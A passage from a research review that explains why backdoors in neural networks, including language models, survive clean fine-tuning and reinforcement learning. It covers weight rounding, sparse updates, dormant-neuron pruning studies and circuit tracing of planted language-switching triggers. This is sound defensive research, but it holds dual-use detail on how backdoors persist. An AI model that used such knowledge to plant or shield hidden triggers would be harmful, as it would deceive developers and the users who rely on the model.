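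A direct test would need backdoors with the same behaviour and the same initial strength, because a stronger backdoor can survive more damage however much the triggered and clean inputs overlap. The choice of similarity measure also matters, because researchers often compare internal representations by cosine similarity, which ignores length. In the two-weight model, strengthening the trigger feature from 1 to 5 lowers the cosine between the triggered and clean inputs from 0.71 to 0.20, but clean training still moves the triggered output by the same amount. The inner product stays at 1, correctly predicting that the effect of clean training doesn't change.

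## Which weights later training changes

The missing-gradient explanation predicts that fine-tuning barely changes a backdoor's weights. Researchers can test this directly by comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, but most of these comparisons use language models without backdoors. They became common after researchers noticed that reinforcement learning seems to leave most of a model's weights exactly the same.

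### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models saved before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include direct preference optimization and similar methods. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had the same value after reinforcement learning, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. Even after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86% of the weights in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, had the same value as before.

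Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs with the unchanged weights frozen to see whether those weights mattered for learning the task. The new models scored at least as well as the originals on the tests, and no weight differed by more than 0.0001 between a new model and its original. In one run, they also tracked the weights during training. About 20% ended up different, 8% changed and then changed back, and 72% never changed.

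A weight can stay the same during later training even if it receives a gradient, because the computer can round its change away. Weights that stay the same may therefore still have received gradients, so a backdoor stored in them is not necessarily safe.

### Rounding

Developers usually store a language model's weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number, so a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size usually doesn't alter its stored value.

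In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) give the example of a weight of 0.01, a typical size in a language model. Its 16-bit value changes only once the weight has moved by about 0.00004. They use a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning, and Adam usually moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, so the change takes about 13 steps in the same direction. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the rate Zhan and colleagues used for supervised fine-tuning of their coding agents, a single step could be enough.

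Miahi and Belilovsky measured this effect in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At each step of reinforcement learning, about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same 16-bit value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same contrast in a model with 30 billion weights, where each update changed more than 99.4% of the weights in 32-bit precision but less than 1% in 16-bit precision.

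Two experiments support the rounding explanation. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in 32-bit arithmetic, and the resulting models performed identically but had almost no unchanged weights. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate and most of the previously unchanged weights changed, which could not have happened if the gradients for those weights had been zero.

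Rounding usually delays a change rather than preventing it. Most training software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights for the optimizer and makes a 16-bit copy to compute the model's outputs. Small changes accumulate in the 32-bit copy until they are large enough to alter the 16-bit one. If developers train directly in 16-bit precision, these small changes are lost. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that such training needs higher learning rates to compensate. Changes still too small to alter the 16-bit copy would also be lost if a developer saved only that copy between two stages of training.

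This delay could help a backdoor survive, because the model also uses its 16-bit weights to respond to the trigger. At 5 × 10⁻⁷, the highest learning rate Zhan and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, a weight of 0.01 would have needed about 80 of the 150 steps to go in the same direction before its 16-bit value changed. Many of the agents' 16-bit weights may therefore have stayed the same throughout reinforcement learning, which would be consistent with the backdoor surviving.

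The measured share of unchanged weights depends on how small a change researchers ignore. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues point out that a fixed tolerance is unreliable because the gap between 16-bit values varies with the size of the weight. A weight of 0.001 can move to the next value by changing only about 0.000008, and the fixed tolerance would count it as unchanged. With a tolerance that scales with the weight, Zhu and colleagues found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The two lowest figures for reinforcement learning came from versions of a model that had trained for unusually long. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found that the share of unchanged weights falls as reinforcement learning continues.

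### Where the changes fall

Rounding explains why so few weights appear to change, but the ones that do are not random. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that started from the same weights and went through reinforcement learning with different data and algorithms. In one layer, for any two of the models, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in at least one had changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

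Reinforcement learning also tended to avoid changing principal weights, which are the largest entries in a simplified version of each weight matrix that keeps only its strongest patterns. Supervised fine-tuning tended to change these weights. Zhu and colleagues argue that each step of reinforcement learning keeps the model close to its current behaviour, and that the pre-trained model's structure then steers the changes towards weights with less influence on its outputs. Rounding also hides the smallest changes.

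To test the role of that structure, they rotated the internal coordinates of some layers without changing the model's outputs. Reinforcement learning then changed a different set of weights in those layers, and the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance. The overlap stayed high in the layers they had not rotated.

Miahi and Belilovsky reconcile these accounts by pointing out that rounding erases weight changes below a certain size, and the low learning rates of reinforcement learning keep most changes below it. Their 99% figure is for a single step and the lower figures are for whole training runs, so they don't conflict. On Zhu and colleagues' view, rounding alone can't explain why different runs change the same weights.

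If a backdoor relied mainly on principal weights, reinforcement learning might disturb it less than supervised fine-tuning would, but it is unknown whether backdoors do rely on them.

### Weight changes are a poor guide to forgetting

The number of weights that training changes is a weak indicator of how much a model's behaviour has changed. In the two-weight model, the backdoor behaviour could survive a change to both weights even though changing only one could remove it.

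Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from those of the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

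$$D=\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

Here x is a prompt from the new task, y is a possible response, and π₀ and π are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models assign to that response. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and large if the fine-tuned model has become unlikely to write what the original usually wrote.

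In a small image network, the divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%. Some large weight changes caused no forgetting, even though some small ones caused a lot. The correlation between divergence and forgetting is strong, but the researchers don't know why a larger divergence on the new task should damage old skills.

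If the same relationship holds for backdoors, clean data that change a model's ordinary answers more should weaken its backdoor more. That would fit the greater success of pirate training on the Llama models. But Shenfeld and colleagues tested only ordinary skills. Their measure gives one number for a whole training run, so it can't explain why the same run affects two triggered responses differently, as happened with the real trigger and its imitations in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

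### Why reinforcement learning may leave a backdoor alone

Reinforcement learning has another feature that may protect a backdoor, which is that the model learns only from responses it writes itself. The gradient in a simple version is

$$\nabla L=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where x is a prompt from the training data D and y is a response sampled from the model. The advantage A is positive when the response earns a higher reward than the model's other responses to that prompt, and negative when it earns a lower one. If every response to a prompt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes no gradient.

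A trainer can penalise the backdoor behaviour only if the model produces it during training, which it almost never does without the trigger. If the chance is one in a billion per response, a run with a million responses has about a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour even once. Rewarding other responses makes the behaviour slightly less likely, but only in proportion to its already tiny probability on prompts without the trigger.

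Clean data for supervised fine-tuning doesn't contain examples of the backdoor behaviour either. But supervised fine-tuning can push a model towards responses it would otherwise hardly ever write, whereas reinforcement learning mostly changes how often the model gives responses it already produces.

When a model rarely gives the right answer, reinforcement learning raises that answer's probability much more slowly than supervised fine-tuning does. If a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one with probability p, supervised fine-tuning on the right answer raises that answer's score with a gradient of size 1 − p. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one gives an average gradient of size p(1 − p), because the model must first produce the right answer. If p is 0.01, the gradients are 0.99 and 0.0099, so the one from reinforcement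 learning is 100 times smaller. A new habit that the model rarely shows, such as pirate speech, would then develop slowly under reinforcement learning and have less chance to spread to triggered prompts.

The weight updates may differ much less than these gradients, because many reinforcement learning algorithms rescale rewards and Adam can turn small but consistent gradients into nearly full-sized steps.

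Shenfeld and colleagues tested the effect of learning from the model's own responses by comparing four training methods on science questions. Two methods used responses the model had just written, and two used responses from elsewhere. In each pair, one method also had the model learn from wrong answers. Models trained on their own responses forgot less, whether or not they learned from wrong answers.

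In the small image network, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the correct labels that would change the model's output probabilities least. Training on a model's own responses therefore seems to help because it keeps the model's behaviour close to what it was.

### Own responses or a low learning rate?

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) questions whether training on a model's own responses matters much. Comparisons of reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning usually change several things at once, including the learning rate. Piskorz and colleagues instead trained small student models to imitate larger teachers and varied only who wrote the training responses.

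| Learning rate | Weights unchanged after 150 steps | Change in average score on unrelated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 85% to 90% | At most 1.3 points |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 52% to 60% | A fall of 11 to 14 points |

The ranges cover responses written by the student and by the teacher, and two ways of comparing the two models' predictions. The learning rate affected how many weights changed far more than who wrote the responses did. In every matched comparison, training on the teacher's responses left at least as many weights unchanged as training on the student's own.

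This contradicts the explanation from Mukherjee and colleagues, who attributed the unchanged weights mainly to training on text that the model was already likely to write. In their experiments, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left about 7% unchanged. However, they relied partly on public models whose training may have differed in other ways.

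The new study is weaker evidence against the sampling argument when applied to reinforcement learning. Even when the student wrote the text, the teacher supplied probabilities for every possible next token, so the student could learn to write tokens it would never have sampled. A reward gives much less information because it scores only what the model wrote. The students also had at most 1.5 billion weights, and none had a backdoor.

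The effect of the learning rate fits the Llama results, in which higher rates removed backdoors faster and successful removals also reduced other abilities. If a low learning rate both leaves more weights unchanged and reduces forgetting, unchanged weights and reduced forgetting will tend to occur together even if neither causes the other. Piskorz and colleagues also found that the students could often learn the new task just as well at the lower rate. A developer could therefore get excellent results on the new task from training that barely changed anything else, including a backdoor.

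### Changes from layer to layer

An older view is that fine-tuning mainly changes the layers near a network's output. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* reported in 2021 that the first layers of BERT, an early language model, changed little during fine-tuning. The evidence came mostly from the representations in each layer. This is consistent with work by Ramasesh and colleagues on image classifiers, where the later layers accounted for most of the forgetting.

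Mukherjee and colleagues found that changes were spread more evenly after reinforcement learning, with a similar share of weights changed in nearly every weight matrix. The exceptions were the normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals and hardly changed. The two findings are compatible, because two layers can have a similar share of changed weights even if the changes are much larger in one of them.

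If fine-tuning changes the early layers least, that could explain why the Llama models still recognised the tag after pirate training, but nobody has shown which layers were responsible.

### Changed weights, gradients and the backdoor's own weights

The statement that later training affects only a small part of a model can mean that training changes few weights, that few weights receive a gradient, or that few weights carry the backdoor. The evidence is better for some of these claims than for others.

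| Claim | Ordinary language models | Backdoored models |
|---|---|---|
| Later training changes few weights | True of reinforcement learning in 16-bit precision, but not in 32-bit | Measured in one layer of an image classifier |
| Few weights receive a gradient | False for reinforcement learning, where about 99% do | Researchers have measured the direction of gradients, but not how many weights receive one |
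| Few weights carry the backdoor | Does not apply | Some evidence from removing neurons and circuits |

The measurement in the first row comes from *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023). The researchers fine-tuned a backdoored classifier on clean images amounting to 5% of its training data, and the attack still succeeded 82% of the time. For most of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans the image for patterns), the overall size of the weights changed only slightly. The missing-gradient explanation predicts this, but the individual weights could have changed more than their overall size did. The measurement also doesn't show whether the backdoor depended on the neurons that changed least.

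The gradient measurements in the second row are those of Cui and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues, described earlier.

Lin and colleagues trained image classifiers to make errors, and their results suggest that training on clean data can change the weights a backdoor uses. They used the changes caused by clean images to choose which weights to reset before fine-tuning. By contrast, *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) assumes that backdoor-related neurons are almost inactive on clean images, in which case the weights leading out of them should receive little gradient. These accounts are difficult to compare because training a model to make errors produces much larger gradients than ordinary clean fine-tuning.

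*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) studied federated learning, where many devices train a shared model, and found that backdoors lasted longer in weights that benign training changes little. This supports a link between how much weights change and how long a backdoor survives, but it doesn't show that backdoors normally end up in weights that change little.

The weights that later training changes may overlap with those that carry the backdoor, even if both sets are small. A circuit the size of the one *SafeSeek* removed (0.42% of the weights) would contain about 34 million weights in a model with 8 billion. If reinforcement learning changed a random 20% of that model's weights, it would change about 7 million of the circuit's weights.

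A proper test would locate the weights that carry a backdoor, fine-tune the model on clean data, and compare how far those weights moved with how far the rest did. It would need to use the 32-bit weights, because rounding to lower precision can hide small changes. No published study seems to have done this in a language model.

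## Pruning studies of image and speech networks: dormant neurons

Comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning shows which weights changed, but not which ones the backdoor needs. Pruning studies can help identify what the backdoor needs by removing neurons and checking whether it still works. One of these studies also gave the best-known explanation of why backdoors survive fine-tuning on clean data: the backdoor depends on dormant neurons, which output zero or nearly zero on clean inputs, so clean data never train them.

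### From backdoor neurons to Fine-Pruning

The idea goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early study of backdoors in image classifiers. In a network that read handwritten digits, the trigger was a bright pixel or a small bright pattern in one corner. Some filters in the first layer seemed only to recognise it. The researchers found no such filters in a traffic-sign network, where the trigger appeared at many sizes and angles. But in that network's last convolutional layer, three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger left the other neurons' activity unchanged.

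Gu and colleagues then retrained the network, which had learned American signs, to classify Swedish ones. It scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a network that never had a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so part of the backdoor's effect had carried over. The same neurons also still responded to the trigger. The retraining replaced only the final, fully connected layers and kept the convolutional layers fixed, so the trigger neurons' weights could not have changed whatever their gradients were. The result therefore doesn't test the missing-gradient explanation.

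*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) turned the observation into a way of removing backdoors. It reproduced three backdoors from earlier work. A face-recognition network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A spoken-digit network reported each digit as the next one up when the recording contained a certain noise. A traffic-sign network misclassified signs with a Post-it note on them.

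Their method needs only clean inputs. The defender runs these through the network and records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. (A neuron here means a whole filter, with its outputs across the image.) The defender then removes the neurons one at a time, starting with the quietest, and checks clean accuracy after each removal. Liu and colleagues knew the triggers, so they could also track the attack success rate, and they saw roughly three phases:

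1. The first neurons to go were silent on both clean and triggered inputs, so removing them changed nothing.
2. The next ones responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs. Attack success fell sharply while clean accuracy held up.
3. After that, pruning reached neurons that clean inputs use, and clean accuracy fell.

Attack success fell sharply only after the researchers had pruned 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. A defender can't measure attack success without the trigger, so they stopped pruning once accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by more than 4%. By then, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

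The attack success rate for traffic signs measures how far the trigger lowers accuracy, as a share of clean accuracy, so it can include errors that a sticker would cause even without a backdoor. In the *BadNets* experiments, a yellow square lowered the accuracy of a network without a backdoor from 90% to 82%, which would count as an attack success rate of about 9%.

Pruning is an intervention, so these results are stronger evidence than a map of which neurons respond to the trigger. They show that the backdoor depended on something in the pruned group. Clean fine-tuning might still have updated those neurons, because a neuron can be essential to the backdoor and also receive a gradient from every clean image.

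### Why a dormant neuron would survive fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues connected the two with an argument about gradients, which has four steps:

1. A backdoor neuron outputs zero on clean inputs, so it contributes nothing to the network's clean answers.
2. A small change to its weights therefore leaves the clean loss as it was.
3. The gradient for those weights is zero, and gradient descent doesn't change them.
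4. When the trigger appears after fine-tuning, the neuron responds as before.

For the ReLU neurons in these networks, the third step follows from the earlier zero-gradient argument if the neuron outputs zero on every clean input. But the pruning method ranks neurons by their average output, and a neuron with a low average may still fire on some clean inputs. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on one clean image in a thousand and zero on the rest. Its average is 0.005, which could easily put it among the least active in the layer. If fine-tuning runs through 100,000 images, about a hundred of them can still give it a nonzero gradient. Liu and colleagues describe the gradients of backdoor neurons as close to zero, and with an optimizer like Adam, such gradients can change the weights much more than gradients of exactly zero would.

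The fourth step also depends on the rest of the network staying much the same. Otherwise, the backdoor can stop working even if its neurons don't change, as happened in the two-weight model.

### The explanation against its own data

In the same paper, the researchers also fine-tuned the three networks on clean data without pruning them, which tests the argument. If the backdoors depended on neurons that clean data never trains, all three should have survived.

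The traffic-sign backdoor survived fine-tuning, with attack success falling only from 99.1% to 92.1%. The speech backdoor also survived, but its success rate fell from 77% to 43.5%, a loss of more than two-fifths that the strict version of the argument doesn't predict. The face backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, while clean accuracy stayed at 97.8%. This result is hard to reconcile with the explanation, especially since the paper shows the backdoor neurons most clearly in the face network.

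Liu and colleagues don't say why the face backdoor was different, so any explanation is conjecture. One possibility, which nobody seems to have checked, is that some of the clean photographs showed people in sunglasses. The backdoor neurons could then have been mostly inactive on average but active on those faces, and fine-tuning would have trained the network to give the right name even when those neurons were active. This would also explain why the other two backdoors survived fine-tuning better, since clean traffic signs are unlikely to carry Post-it notes and clean recordings are unlikely to contain the trigger noise.

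Another possibility is that fine-tuning changed the layers before or after the dormant neurons, and that the face backdoor was more sensitive to such changes. But clean accuracy was the same before and after fine-tuning, so there may have been little error to drive these changes. The amount of poisoned data is a less promising explanation. The traffic-sign network was trained on one triggered copy of every clean image, which may have helped its backdoor last. However, the face network was probably trained on a larger share of triggered examples than the speech network, yet only the face backdoor vanished. The paper reports one result for each network, so the difference could also be partly due to chance.

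The researchers recommended pruning first and then fine-tuning, which they call fine-pruning. This reduced attack success to 0% for faces, 2% for speech and 29% for traffic signs. In their account, pruning removes the dormant neurons that fine-tuning leaves unchanged, and fine-tuning then repairs the damage to clean accuracy and weakens any part of the backdoor that remains in active neurons.

The combination might work better than fine-tuning alone for a simpler reason. Pruning makes the network worse at its ordinary task, so fine-tuning starts with more error to correct and changes the remaining weights more. By the overlap-times-error account, these larger changes should weaken a backdoor even if none of the pruned neurons contributed to it. Removing other neurons until clean accuracy fell by the same amount, then fine-tuning, would help test this explanation, but the paper does not include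 that control.

### Backdoors in neurons that are already busy

Liu and colleagues also showed that a backdoor doesn't have to use dormant neurons. They built a second version of each backdoor that relied on the same neurons as the clean task. In the speech and traffic-sign networks, only 3% to 15% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were active on clean or triggered inputs, so pruning the least active neurons removed only ones that neither the clean task nor the backdoor used. In the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time pruning disabled the backdoor.

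This gives a second, better test, because the task and trigger stay the same while the backdoor's location changes. If dormancy protects a backdoor from fine-tuning, the shared-neuron version should be easier to remove.

| Network | Original backdoor, before and after clean fine-tuning | Shared-neuron backdoor, before and after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% → 0% | 99.8% → 0% |
| Speech | 77% → 43.5% | 78% → 52% |
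| Traffic signs | 99.1% → 92.1% | 89.9% → 41.9% |

Only the traffic-sign result supports the prediction, and that comparison is imperfect because the second version started out weaker. In the speech network, fine-tuning was slightly less effective against the shared-neuron backdoor. In the face network, it removed both versions, so there was no difference between them. Dormancy may protect some backdoors, but it can't be the only protection, because the shared-neuron speech backdoor kept two-thirds of its success without it.

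The paper suggests two ways a backdoor could work through neurons that clean inputs activate. The trigger could switch these neurons off, or it could drive one to an unusually high output, so that the network distinguishes the trigger by how strongly the neuron fires. In both cases clean inputs give the neuron a gradient, so the backdoor would have to survive fine-tuning for some other reason, such as a small error on the clean data or changes that cancel out.

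Larger and more natural triggers may also involve more neurons. *FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) used changes to the whole face as triggers, including a smile, raised eyebrows and the ageing filter of a photo app. Each of the eight triggers strongly activated several neurons in the second-to-last layer. This rules out a single backdoor neuron, which some detection methods look for, but the neurons involved could still be a small fraction of the layer. The result also doesn't show how active those neurons were on ordinary faces.

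*Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger challenge. The researchers studied spiking networks, whose neurons emit a pulse only when their accumulated input crosses a threshold. The data came from cameras that record changes in brightness as a stream of events, and the trigger was a change in the timing of those events. The researchers pruned the neurons with the lowest firing rates on clean data until clean accuracy had fallen by about four percentage points. Across six combinations of dataset and network, attack success didn't change in three. In the other three it fell by 12 to 28 points on average, but results varied so much between runs that the researchers don't count the two largest falls as a consistent effect.

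They think pruning failed because the poisoned examples kept their correct labels, so the network learned to associate the trigger with a class through neurons it already used for that class. That is plausible, but their main evidence is that pruning failed. They pruned only one layer and didn't trace which neurons responded to the timing change. They also left out the fine-tuning stage, so the experiment doesn't show whether a backdoor in neurons the network already uses would survive further training.

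### Finding backdoor neurons by their sensitivity

Later methods looked for the neurons a backdoor needs without relying on dormancy. The best known is Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which Wu and Wang introduced in 2021 in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*. They scaled each neuron's weights and bias up or down by a limited amount, choosing the changes that most increased the network's error on clean images. These changes caused errors more easily in backdoored networks than in normal ones. The backdoored networks also tended to misclassify images as the backdoor's target class, even though no trigger was present, which suggests that the changes had activated part of the backdoor.

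The method learns a score for each neuron based on how much clean accuracy depends on it and how much harm it does under these changes, then removes the lowest-scoring neurons. In one ResNet-18 classifier, removing 233 of 4,810 neurons (about 5%) cut attack success from 100% to 0.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.8% to 93.4%. This involved no fine-tuning, so the result is good evidence that the backdoor depended on a small part of the network.

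The number of neurons that pruning removes to disable a backdoor varies with the architecture. In a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, removing two neurons was enough. In a fully connected network for the same digits, the method removed 560 of 2,000 neurons, and clean accuracy fell from 98% to 94%. Wu and Wang suspect that neurons for a simple trigger tend to be in the early convolutional layers, which a fully connected network doesn't have.

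They explained the sensitivity by assuming that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean images until the changes activate them. Their comparison with ordinary fine-tuning casts doubt on that assumption, at least in its strict form. The table gives the remaining attack success rates for two backdoors, one triggered by a small checkerboard and the other by faint noise over the whole image. Both started at about 100%, and each figure is an average of five runs.

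| Method | Checkerboard: 50 clean images | 500 | 5,000 | Noise: 50 clean images | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 82.6% | 11.7% | 2.6% | 100% | 47.2% | 0.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 30.7% | 5.3% | 1.8% | 99.9% | 65.4% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 0.5% | 2.1% |

With 5,000 clean images, plain fine-tuning nearly erased both of these backdoors and the four others in the study, so dormancy on average didn't protect them. If clean images never activated the backdoor's neurons, those neurons should have received no gradient, however many images were used. A larger set may include a few images that do activate them. Or the extra variety may have changed the rest of the network enough to break the backdoor while leaving those neurons unchanged. The fine-tuning was disruptive enough to lower clean accuracy in the checkerboard network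 from about 94% to 88%.

Researchers can also look for backdoor neurons by the size of their weights. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* found that neurons with larger weights contributed more to the backdoor. Its defense trains on clean data, but calculates each update after slightly shifting the weights in a direction that raises the loss. This considerably shrank the weights of the backdoor-related neurons. Clean data can therefore change these neurons under the right training procedure, although the shift may itself activate neurons that would otherwise have stayed dormant.

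### Localisation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who know the trigger can measure a neuron's sensitivity to it directly. For neuron k, the trigger-activated change is

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\lVert f_k(x)-f_k(x')\big\rVert$$

where D is a set of clean images, x′ is image x with the trigger added, and f_k is the neuron's output. Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, measured it for 512 neurons in networks with common kinds of backdoor. The values were much higher than in networks without one, and some neurons stood out clearly from the rest.

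This supports localisation, the claim that a small group of neurons carries most of the backdoor, but not dormancy, the claim that the backdoor's neurons are silent on clean images. For example, a neuron whose output rises from 3 to 9 when the trigger appears has a large trigger-activated change, but it is active on clean images and can receive a gradient from them. The missing-gradient explanation needs dormancy but not localisation, so it could be true of a backdoor that used many silent neurons.

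The pruning results from the same study suggest that the neurons a backdoor depends on are often not the quietest ones. Xu and colleagues tested twelve existing backdoors against four pruning methods, and removing quiet neurons worked worst. Even when followed by fine-tuning, a combination called fine-pruning, it left attack success at 72% for a small patch and almost 100% for a blended image, whereas Adversarial Neuron Pruning left about 1% or less for both. Part of the gap may arise because fine-pruning normally prunes only the last convolutional layer, while Adversarial Neuron Pruning prunes all of them. Even so, the backdoors clearly depended on neurons that a search for the quietest ones missed.

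*Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) and *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) also found that pruning quiet neurons couldn't remove a backdoor from an image classifier without a substantial loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Both studies tested new backdoors designed to be hard to detect, which may not be typical. Pruning was partly effective in *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025), which studied networks that generate molecules. Pruning the quietest 20% of neurons and then fine-tuning cut attack success from 100% to 67%, while the share of valid molecules stayed at 97%. Pruning 30% cut attack success only to 54% and lowered the share of valid molecules to 86%. At most half of that backdoor seems to have been in neurons the network could spare.

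The older picture of dormant backdoor neurons is still influential. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that removal methods often exploit the concentration of a backdoor in a few neurons, but it describes the inactivity of those neurons on clean data as a hypothesis. The evidence from classifiers supports this distinction, because many common backdoors do depend on a small group of neurons, but nobody has shown that the group is usually inactive on clean inputs.

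How concentrated a backdoor is in particular neurons doesn't reliably predict whether it survives fine-tuning either. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the networks with the twelve existing backdoors on clean images, without any pruning, attack success fell below 4% for five of them and stayed above 88% for four. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning, also on clean images, brought all twelve down to 24% or less. Xu and colleagues then built a backdoor that was spread across neurons throughout the network, with no prominent group. Three versions of it started with attack success rates of 93% to 98% and still had rates of 83% to 94% after plain fine-tuning. A backdoor can therefore survive clean fine-tuning without having a small set of dedicated neurons.

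## Tracing triggers inside language models: separate or shared machinery?

Researchers have traced some backdoors in language models from the trigger to the output, which shows more directly than pruning whether a backdoor has its own machinery. The most detailed work uses Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. Gaperon's developers planted two harmless triggers in the pre-training data, each a sequence of three Latin words. One makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other in German. The models also write French and German without a trigger, so researchers can check whether triggered and ordinary output use the same parts of the model.

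### Patching and probing

Activation patching measures how much one component of a network contributes to a behaviour. Researchers run the model on a triggered prompt and save its activations, the numbers that each component outputs. They then run it on a corrupted copy, with noise or other words in place of the trigger, and the model carries on in English. Finally, they repeat the corrupted run but give one component its saved activation. If the output moves back towards French, that component carried information about the trigger. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, express the effect as a percentage:

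$$\text{recovery}=100\times\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{triggered}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here D is the average score the model gives to a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones. Median D was about 5.5 on triggered prompts and −0.9 on corrupted ones, so a component with 62% recovery raises D from −0.9 to about 3. Researchers can also run the test in reverse, putting a corrupted activation into a triggered run to see whether the behaviour stops.

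A linear probe is a small classifier, much like the film-review one, that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in a simple form, though the network may not use it. The information may still be present when the probe fails, but in a form the probe didn't learn.

### The trigger and ordinary French share attention heads

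In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the Gaperon triggers work through the attention heads that normally control the output language. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a text. To find the trigger heads, the researchers compared each real trigger with ten fake Latin ones of the same length and patched every head in turn. To find the language heads, they left the trigger out and compared texts that began in French or German with the same texts in English. They then measured the overlap between the ten heads with the largest effects in each test using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

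Three to six of the ten heads matched across the three model sizes and two languages, giving an index between 0.18 and 0.43. The expected index for two random lists is below 0.01. Many of the same heads also carried information about Italian and Spanish, which had no triggers, so these heads aren't a by-product of the planted triggers. The most strongly shared head in each model also gave similar outputs for the trigger and for ordinary text in the same language, with a cosine similarity of 0.37 to 0.80 in five of the six cases and 0.13 in the other.

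Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language components instead of forming new circuits. Their evidence for this is stronger for how the model produces the output than for how it recognises the trigger. Both tests score a head by how much it raises the probability of a French or German word, so a head that helps the model write French can appear on both lists regardless of how the model recognised the trigger. In the 8B model, most of the trigger heads were in the last third of the network, but the trigger signal had already formed in the first eighth.

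The shared heads are also not always necessary. Removing them made the models worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it.

### From trigger to French in the 8B model

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B model, which they number from 0 to 31. They found three stages:

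1. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last position of the prompt. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%.
2. The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers. Probes that distinguish French from English mostly classify the activations there as English, yet corrupting that one position at any layer stops the switch to French.
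3. In the last layer, the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position separately, turns the signal into high scores for French tokens. Its recovery is about 62%.

The early heads' effects vanished when the researchers shuffled the trigger's nine tokens, so these heads respond to the trigger itself and not just to unfamiliar Latin. The order of whole words mattered much less. The trigger still worked at least 96% of the time in four of the five other word orders, and 70% of the time in the fifth, complete reversal.

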